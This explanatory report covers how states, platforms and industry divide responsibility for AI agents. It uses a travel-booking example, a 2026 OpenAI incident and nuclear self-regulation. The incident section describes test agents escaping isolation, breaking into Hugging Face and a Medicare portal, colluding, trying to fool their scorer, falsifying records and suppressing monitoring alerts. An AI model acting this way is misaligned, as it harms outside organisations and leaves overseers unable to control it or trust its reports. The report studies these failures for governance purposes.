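# Public-private governance of AI agents: how states, platforms and industry divide responsibility

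## What AI agents are and which duties have to be divided

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, accounts or websites, with limited human direction. Companies use agents for software, customer service and purchasing, and individuals use them for shopping and travel. An agent acts on computers and services that mostly belong to others, often in several countries at once. Governments, the companies that build and use agents, and the shops, browsers and payment networks where agents operate therefore share the work of keeping them safe. Public-private governance is the set of arrangements for dividing that work.

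No definition of an AI agent is generally accepted, as the Singapore officials who wrote guidance on agents acknowledge (Raji and Bashir 2026, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues 2026), the latest edition of a public catalogue of agent products, offers a practical test. It lists only products that can work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on their own from a general instruction, change things on a computer as well as read them, and adapt to new tasks. In Raji and Bashir's travel example, a chatbot can draft an itinerary, but an agent also books it and makes sure that it does not clash with the traveller's other appointments.

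The person still sets the goal, but the agent is free to choose the means. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls this freedom "solution autonomy". The trouble for regulators starts here, because the means can surprise everybody. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude to run an office vending machine at a profit. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that Claude found the right drinks and suppliers, then sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

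### Who takes part in one booking

Suppose a consultancy in Dublin gives its staff an agent for business travel. A consultant asks it to book a trip to Seoul for a meeting on Tuesday, with a hotel close to the client's office, for less than €1,800. The agent reads her calendar, compares flights and hotels, fills in forms on two websites and pays with the company card. The hotel's form requires a passport number, so the agent searches the company's mail, finds a passport scan from a former customer with the same surname, and sends it to the hotel.

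| Party | Who it is | In the trip to Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trains the underlying AI model | A laboratory in California |
| Agent builder | The company that turns a model into an agent by adding instructions, tools and permissions | A software firm in Berlin |
| Deployer | The organisation or person that puts the agent to work | The Dublin consultancy, which set the budget and chose who may use the agent |
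| User | The person who gives the instruction | The consultant |
| Tool provider | Whoever supplies the software or data connection through which the agent acts | The makers of the flight-search and mail connectors |
| Platform | A service on which agents run or act | The cloud host, the airline's and hotel's websites, the card network |
| Affected stranger | Someone who bears the consequences without having taken part | The former customer whose passport scan is now in Seoul |
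| States | Governments with a legal claim on some part of the chain | Ireland, Germany, the United States, South Korea |

One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind its ChatGPT Agent, builds the agent and hosts the virtual computer on which it works. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, builds on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to its customers. (Writers also use the words differently: Reed and colleagues give the name "deployer" to what the table calls the agent builder.)

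### Six duties and why nobody can perform them all

Somebody first has to write rules for the booking, such as how much the agent may spend without asking, which mailboxes it may open, and whether it has to tell the hotel that it is a machine. Checking compliance with those rules is a separate duty. Another is admission, the decision to let an agent onto the market, into the company's network or through the hotel's website. While the agent runs, somebody has to watch it and be able to stop it. Once the passport scan has gone astray, somebody has to investigate the failure, and somebody has to pay for the harm.

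The California laboratory can test and retrain its model, but it has never seen the consultancy's mailbox. Gardhouse and colleagues point out more generally that a model developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only after others have combined the model with particular tools and settings. The Berlin firm can narrow the agent's permissions but cannot alter the model. The consultancy can switch the agent off but cannot remove the scan from the hotel's computers. The hotel could have refused the agent entry if it had recognised it as an agent. An Irish regulator can fine the consultancy but has no power to search an office in Seoul. The former customer has the strongest interest in an investigation but holds none of the logs.

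A company that trained the model, built the agent and ran the platform would come closer to covering the whole list of duties. Staufer and colleagues observe that such integration lets OpenAI coordinate safety measures across ChatGPT Agent in a way that most builders, who rent their models, cannot. But such a company would also write its own rules, check its own compliance and investigate its own failures. The man whose passport went to Seoul has little reason to accept the findings of such an investigation, so some duties have to go to someone else, even when the company is capable.

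### The many-hands problem

Scholars call this the problem of many hands, in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that knowledge, control and legal duty end up with different ones. Gardhouse and colleagues trace the term to earlier work on computing, including a 1996 article by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives an everyday example from OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. A user asks it to organise project materials and send an update, and a confidential file goes out with the message. The fault might lie in the vague instruction, the agent's planning, the plugin that fetched the file or the settings that allowed it to be sent.

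Law usually assumes that the party it holds responsible could foresee and control the risk. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a business that uses an agent often could not. Companies further up the chain may keep a model's weaknesses confidential. They may not know about those weaknesses. Or the weakness may not exist until someone joins two components that each worked well alone. This is roughly what happened with the passport, where the mail search and the hotel form both worked.

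Each group in the industry thinks another should be responsible for what AI agents do. For *Governing AI Agents*, Mohanty (2026) interviewed staff at AI laboratories, start-ups and research organisations. Model developers said responsibility belongs with whoever is closest to where the agent acts, because developers see little of their customers' systems and their contracts restrict them from looking. Deployers said the developers design the guardrails and dictate how anyone may use the agent. Both descriptions seem accurate, which makes responsibility hard to assign.

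One solution is to hold a single party responsible for everything. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns final responsibility to the end user, who chose to use the whole chain of services. On this view, a user who has agreed to the terms is responsible for safe use, and the provider is responsible only for serious bugs. This rule is clear, but the consultant in Dublin could not have known how the agent would look for a passport number. Reed and colleagues point out that people's legal responsibility for a tool or a human agent is normally limited, and depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took. Gardhouse and colleagues add that American software vendors have in some settings pushed risk management onto their customers, with poor results where the customers had no practical control.

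The Reserve Bank of India has suggested a stronger version for finance, which Mohanty cites: the regulated firm stays liable for its customers' losses. This compensates the customers, but it doesn't fix the flaw if the flaw is in a model the firm cannot change. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated business primarily responsible and add duties for companies further up the supply chain, in proportion to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft, which sells agents, funded their research, though the proposal would put more duties on companies in its position. The proposal would be hard to apply in practice because someone would have to measure those contributions after every failure.

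### How much the state does

The state's role in dividing the duties ranges from almost no involvement to almost complete control. With voluntary commitments, companies publish promises that nobody can enforce, as when the Berlin firm announces that its agent will ask before it pays. Under self-regulation, an industry writes and applies rules without legal compulsion. An association of travel-agent builders, for example, might adopt a code and expel members who break it. Under co-regulation, private bodies still write or apply the rules, but the state sets their limits and can step in. The state has more control under delegated certification, where a state agency holds the legal power of approval but assigns the work to private staff or firms. Under direct regulation, officials write the spending limit into law and send their own inspectors.

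Mohanty thinks voluntary commitments are the most pragmatic starting point for governing AI agents, because the technology changes quickly and the industry agrees on little. He also reports that a senior researcher described them as "trust me bro". He proposes adding technical standards, because without them each company interprets the same promise differently and nobody can verify it. He would then add independent verification and certification.

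States rely on private bodies partly because they struggle to hire technical staff. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, senior technical posts at the European Union's AI Office pay between $52,000 and $109,000 a year, while METR, a private organisation that tests AI models, offers research engineers and similar staff $200,000 to $340,000. An agency that can't match private salaries may be able to write a rule but still depend on outsiders to test for compliance. It therefore makes little sense to place a whole country or industry at one point on the scale, since the state can be strict about admission but take no part in investigation.

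Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator should move along such a scale according to how firms behave. The regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning, then imposes civil penalties, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. They argued that most firms will cooperate with a regulator that treats them as trustworthy, and that punishing everyone from the start breeds resistance. Firms that would rather cheat also cooperate, because they know the regulator can escalate, even if it rarely uses the most severe sanction. For the same reasons, Ayres and Braithwaite recommended enforced self-regulation, in which a firm writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them.

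All this depends on a regulator that notices violations and deals with the same firm repeatedly. Agents make both harder. A warning letter takes weeks, but an agent can do irreversible damage in one session. For example, an executive told Mohanty about agents that erased a company's entire production codebase. Starting with mild enforcement is risky when one failure can do great harm.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) asks at what point in a firm's work a rule should apply. A regulator can prescribe the equipment, prescribe the result or require the firm to plan. American food-safety rules, for example, require meat and seafood processors to identify the points where contamination could enter, decide how to control each one and keep records. The paper argues that planning requirements suit industries whose firms differ widely and whose results are hard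 for an outsider to measure, since the firms know their own processes best. AI agents fit that description well, because no inspector could write one list of precautions for a travel agent, a coding agent and a sales agent.

The main weakness is that nobody can say exactly what good planning looks like. A firm can file a long plan and change nothing, and a regulator needs considerable expertise to notice. Reed and colleagues found that the British and European regimes they studied already rely on firms to identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure and correct what went wrong. Unpredictable agents add a further problem, because the firm may not get past the first step of identifying the risks. The Dublin consultancy could write a decent plan only if the parties in Berlin and California told it what they know.

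### What builders disclose

Developers disclose rather little about their agents publicly. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat assistants, 13 business-automation products and 5 agents that operate a browser or device. US-incorporated companies make 21 of them and Chinese companies make 5. Almost all run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a fault in one model family could affect many products at once.

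The researchers looked for eight items of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card, a safety document, about the agent itself rather than its underlying model. Nine had published capability benchmarks. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only 4 disclose any safety evaluation of the agent's behaviour, according to the AI Agent Index website. More of the agents, 20 of the 30, have documented pause or stop controls.

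These figures show what companies publish, which is not necessarily what they do. A company may test thoroughly without publishing the results, and only four companies gave the researchers substantive comments on their entries. The sample also leaves out specialised agents and those that AI companies use internally, and individual entries will have become dated since December. The figures don't show a trend either, because the two editions used different samples. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) reported that fewer than 20% of developers in the first edition disclosed a formal safety policy, compared with half of the agents in the new one, but the first edition covered 67 agents under looser criteria and included academic projects. The figures do show that a deployer who has to plan for an agent's risks will usually find little public information to help.

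Borders and platforms make every duty harder to assign. The trip to Seoul involves four legal systems, and Mohanty describes a worse case, in which a foreign attacker tricks a bank's onboarding agent into creating false accounts, the bank's lending and payment agents treat them as genuine, and the money is abroad before any human notices. Platforms complicate matters even within one country. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, explain that online services attribute actions to accounts, whereas an agent may log in once and carry out thousands of actions across several services, on behalf of more than one person. Each service's logs cover only the actions taken there. Common protocols for agents are spreading, but Staufer and colleagues found only one product, ChatGPT Agent, that signed its web requests cryptographically so that a website could verify their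 origin. An agent can also reach a platform that never agreed to deal with its builder or deployer, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

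## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach

OpenAI trained the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, turned them into agents, gave them their task and ran the computers they worked on. Three weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In both cases, the agents went beyond the test environment OpenAI had prepared for them. Neither case involved the long chain of companies behind the trip to Seoul, so it was fairly clear who could have stopped the agents at the source. Even so, OpenAI took nine days to discover one incident and up to eight weeks to discover the other. It then took another month to tell the Australian government.

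### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found each other

The attack ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed it first. The company's monitoring software uses language models to separate real alarms from routine noise. Staff closed the gap the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with public models. Hugging Face did not know which model drove the agents.

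Safety filters slowed Hugging Face's investigation. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The filters did not restrain the attacker, because OpenAI had turned off some of its own safeguards for the test to measure what its models could do at full strength.

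According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Neither company knew yet that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of those credentials after the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

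A verifiable identity that tied each agent to the company responsible for it might have shortened this exchange. But these agents used other people's credentials, so such an identity alone would have done little against them. A platform would also have to refuse anything that arrived without one.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules of their test. On 27 June, responders traced a monitoring alarm to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. After a second alarm on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of a shared internal server. OpenAI took that server offline, told its supplier about the flaw and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the attack began. When the tests resumed, the leaders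 responsible for incident response still did not realise how much the agents were communicating with one another.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The June and July alarms concerned its own systems, which may explain why nobody thought of outsiders. The observation in May is harder to excuse, because it included internet access that OpenAI had forbidden. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and did not act on others. Someone at OpenAI had the information and authority to halt the test two weeks before the attack. No outside body had set a rule about when to halt it, so the decision rested with whoever was on call.

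Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own servers, but only OpenAI could shut down the models that drove them. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test from running and cut its research systems' access to outside networks. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family was shut down, and on 25 July the company stopped training and running the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Even a company that owns every part of an agent may need more than a week to be sure it has stopped everything.

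### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many agents realised the activity was out of bounds and joined in anyway.

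The three investigators agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. They planned to spend two days at its offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice as gaps in the data became clear. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI gave them around 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used. They also spoke to nine researchers. Few companies hand over this much after a failure, and the investigators call the exercise an excellent precedent.

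The terms were still narrow. OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had requested itself. They covered the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning and collaboration. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the intrusion, the quality of the company's own investigation, its planned repairs, the warnings in May and the damage to OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues could therefore explain what the agents did, but had no mandate to ask why staff let the test continue on 27 June. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped check OpenAI's findings about the intrusion, but it worked for OpenAI and assisted the company's lawyers.

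OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It cut some details of how the main model was trained and used, and the investigators marked the cut. They say OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

The evidence also limited the investigation. The investigators could not question the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search them directly. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

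There were too many transcripts for people to read in six days, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and accepted the agents' point of view too readily, and they could not rule out that it had lied.

Despite these limits, the outside report gave a different explanation of the agents' motives. OpenAI's first public statement (OpenAI 2026) described agents intent on stealing the answers to their test, and its August technical report gave much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents had already worked out that their task was impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be broken in the intended way.

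This disagreement matters in practice because a company that blames stolen answers will guard the answers better, while one that blames impossible tasks will also change the test. OpenAI does list impossible tasks among the causes. But the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before the two were published on the same day, and checking it was outside their remit, so readers have to reconcile the two accounts themselves.

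A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, by law if necessary. METR has since asked for much of this. It wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If access depends on an invitation, companies with more to hide, where access is needed most, can decline to invite anyone.

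### An email to a public inbox

The Medicare breach began in the early morning of 19 June in Australia (18 June in California), after OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords.

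Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the breach. OpenAI discovered it only after the Hugging Face attack prompted the company to search its records of past training and tests. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. At 2:42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.

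The email went unread for more than 35 hours, until staff found it in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. By then officials were worried that OpenAI would make an announcement before the government was ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach in late September.

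The table counts the delays from 11 July for Hugging Face and from 19 June, Australian time, for Medicare.

| Delay | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the intrusion until OpenAI identified it | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| From OpenAI's discovery until it told the victim | Same day | At least 29 days |
| From the start until the victim knew | At most 5 days, through its own monitoring | 84 days, through OpenAI's email |
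| From the start until the public knew | 5 days | More than 13 weeks |

News of the breach reached the Prime Minister's office 92 days after it happened. OpenAI did not write to anyone in Australia for the first 83 days. The government took the other nine to pass the message along, so better handling in Canberra would have saved about a week.

Hugging Face did better mainly because it could detect the attack itself. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. The government's knowledge depended on the honesty of the company whose agent had broken in, and indirectly on Hugging Face, whose discovery had led OpenAI to look. If Hugging Face's monitoring had been as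 weak as the portal's, both incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

Kwon apologised and gave two reasons for the delay. OpenAI wanted to understand the facts before it spoke to those affected, and its staff saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell, he explained in testimony covered by KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Both reasons sound believable, but they make notification the last step of an investigation. Even an incomplete early warning helps, because the victim can close the security gap and save its own logs. Services Australia lost at least 29 days in which it could have done so.

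OpenAI now says it will notify victims even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. Kwon said the company monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for forbidden contact with the internet. He said this had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. That is a large improvement, but it depends on a company policy that OpenAI can change. Kwon said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report because it would set "clear expectations". In November, expert advisers to California's governor proposed cutting the state's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and giving officials an emergency shutdown power, CalMatters reported.

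By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review goes back to tests from November 2025. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day on the review, which uses around 7,000 specialised processors. No Australian agency could repeat the review, because OpenAI holds the records.

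### Tests at other companies

Anthropic, Meta and Google also had incidents during tests in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests that the news agency Anadolu described as misconfigured. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. These cases vary widely in seriousness, so the total is a poor measure of how often agents break into someone else's system.

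Developers also give some of their testing to outsiders, which raises the problem of many hands again. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has said incidents involving Irregular, a private firm that tests AI models, and the British government's AI Security Institute were separate from the Hugging Face attack. When an outside firm sets up a test, it decides how well to isolate the agents. The developer knows more about what the model might try, and may have turned off its safeguards for the test. The tester would be responsible for a mistake in the settings, but it can only choose sensible settings if the developer has shared what it knows. Their contract should therefore say who watches the test and who can stop it, and require each to warn the other.

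Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company was reporting on its own records, and nobody in Australia could check its findings.

### California's case against OpenAI

US states applied the first legal pressure. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported in early August that 15 state attorneys general had ordered OpenAI to keep everything about the intrusion. The federal government has acted more slowly, though the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, and the Senate have opened inquiries.

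California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had some influence over OpenAI. He had approved its restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to a Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Bonta's office served a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November.

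Both claims in the suit rest on much older and more general law. One uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta says the company promised strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

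The other claim is public nuisance, which in California means conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This looks like the harder claim to prove, because Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached personal data at Medicare. A court would have to decide whether a risk to many people is enough when the known damage has been limited. The state's best evidence is that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. However, the state has not shown that each of these incidents was an attack on an outsider.

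Bonta wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties whom the state may name later. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, less than half of what OpenAI says it spends on its review in a day. A court could instead count each person who heard a misleading promise, for example, and reach a much larger sum. On the first count, though, the court order matters far more than the fine. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would require monitoring systems and secure test environments, which means a judge would be setting safety rules that neither the legislature nor the industry had written in time.

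OpenAI told the press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with Bonta's office. This is not yet a legal defence, and it may be an awkward one in court, because if every laboratory knows that agents misbehave in tests, OpenAI will find it harder to claim that it was taken by surprise. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these arguments.

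### What the law leaves open

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, covers lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. A company that developed, modified or used the system may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore could not answer a claim by Hugging Face simply by saying that its agents attacked on their own.

The law doesn't make the company automatically liable, however. A defendant can still dispute that its system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame others for part of the harm. In a case brought by Hugging Face, OpenAI might argue that no one expected hundreds of agents to work together. It might also point to the flaw in its supplier's software, the credentials that users had left exposed online and the weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. Hugging Face would cite the warnings of May,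 June and July in response. The case would depend on what OpenAI's staff knew and when, a question that the terms of the METR and Redwood investigation excluded.

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. The trip to Seoul shows how one could arise even under AB 316. The California laboratory couldn't blame the model's autonomy for the misdirected passport scan, but it could blame the Berlin firm's permissions or the Dublin consultancy's mailbox. The former customer would have to prove who contributed what. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI filled all these roles, so the case is easier than most future ones will be.

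The duty to pay for the damage has received the least attention. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. OpenAI helped with the investigation and admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its cybersecurity models, which is useful but doesn't cover those costs. Penalties in the California suit would go to public funds. The suit also asks OpenAI to restore money or property it acquired through unfair competition, but Hugging Face spent its money mostly on repairs, and OpenAI never received it. A company in this position would probably have to bring its own claim or settle privately.

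Australia faces the additional problem that OpenAI is abroad. The government has set up a task force and is considering whether the breach broke Australian law. Section 478.1 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to access restricted data without authority, and the offence can cover conduct abroad if the result occurs in Australia. But a prosecutor must prove that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Kwon called the breach accidental, and no employee is known to have ordered it. The Code also allows a court to find a company at fault if its corporate culture tolerated the offence, though it would be hard to apply that rule to something an AI agent did during a test. Australian investigators would also need evidence that is mostly in California.

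Parliament has little practical power over a witness who lives abroad. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend the hearing and sent Kwon instead. The government could set conditions on OpenAI's business in Australia, although The Straits Times notes that it also wants American AI companies to invest there. It is more likely to legislate. Information Age expects a dedicated AI safety bill in 2027, and the government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI.

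Under a reporting law, Australia would only have to prove that a company failed to report a breach, which is much easier than proving criminal intent. If the law had set a deadline of 48 hours after discovery, OpenAI would have had to write by 14 August, almost four weeks before it did. The law could not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach. To shorten that period, Australia would need either to require developers to monitor their tests or to have a Medicare portal that can detect an intruder by itself.

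## Nuclear power and chemicals: industry bodies with and without sanctions

METR and Redwood Research could examine OpenAI's agents because OpenAI invited them. American nuclear companies accept a much deeper inspection about every two years from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in December 1979, nine months after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The chemical industry responded to the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, with a programme called Responsible Care. Both are forms of self-regulation, but a nuclear company that ignores INPO risks its insurance and its managers' jobs, whereas a chemical company that neglected Responsible Care in the 1990s faced few consequences.

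### How INPO inspects a plant

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island wanted stricter federal rules, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". This was a big change for the companies, each of which *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes as an "island unto itself" before the accident. They began to cooperate because they were hostages in the sense of Rees's title, since another accident at the worst-run plant could have closed the best-run ones too.

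In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It found that an inspection team has about 20 members. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies for that one visit. They spend two weeks analysing the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more on their report. They watch operators at work and in a simulator, and they avoid checklists because these encourage people to tick boxes. INPO and the operators write the standards together, often above the legal minimum. Between visits INPO now tracks each plant's operating data and lets companies compare their reactors with the rest of the industry, according to one of its executives in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry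 growth* (2026).

INPO grades each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives of all the operating companies (26 at the time of the oil spill study) in a private room and reveals every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. The other executives often lend staff to help. At dinner INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, an honour that one former nuclear executive compared to an Academy Award.

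The grades also affect what a company pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, covers damage to the plants themselves. Its staff read the grades at INPO's office, and it charges less for plants with the best grades. A company that left INPO would have to prove to the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover. INPO can also suspend a member, but by 2007 it had never needed to.

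INPO cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and alerts it to serious problems at particular plants. INPO also avoids the hiring problem of the EU's AI Office, because the operators fund it and it matches the salaries they pay.

### The Peach Bottom shutdown

INPO's inspectors reported declining performance at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, in December 1984. A year later they gave it a rating of 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the owner's chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". The rating improved to 4 in October 1986. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. In interviews with the company, staff described rubber-band fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

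These details come from a confidential letter that Pate wrote to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC. Pate complained that senior managers still blamed the plant's staff and refused to accept responsibility. Austin resigned within weeks and the chief executive retired in April, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. The reactors stayed shut for about two years or more, and press reports put the cost at $250 million to $300 million.

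The National Commission presents Peach Bottom as the case that established INPO's authority. The managers' departure supports this, but the plant ran for 15 months after INPO noticed the problem and gave it the lowest grade, and it took a government order to stop the reactors. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credited INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and private peer review rather than to federal authority or penalties. At Peach Bottom, though, the chief executive had seen the reviews and become defensive.

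### Whether INPO made plants safer

Nuclear plants have improved greatly since INPO began, by the industry's usual measures. The figures below come from INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

| Indicator | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor (actual output as a share of the maximum) | 63% | Above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant per year | 6 | 0 at most plants |
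| Workers' collective radiation dose | High | Lower by a factor of 7 |
| Industrial accident rate | High | Lower by a factor of 7 |

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators replaced equipment and gained experience. Every operator joined INPO, so there is no group of non-members for comparison. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 tried to model INPO's effect and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A model can adjust for some of the other changes, but not for the lack of a comparison group.

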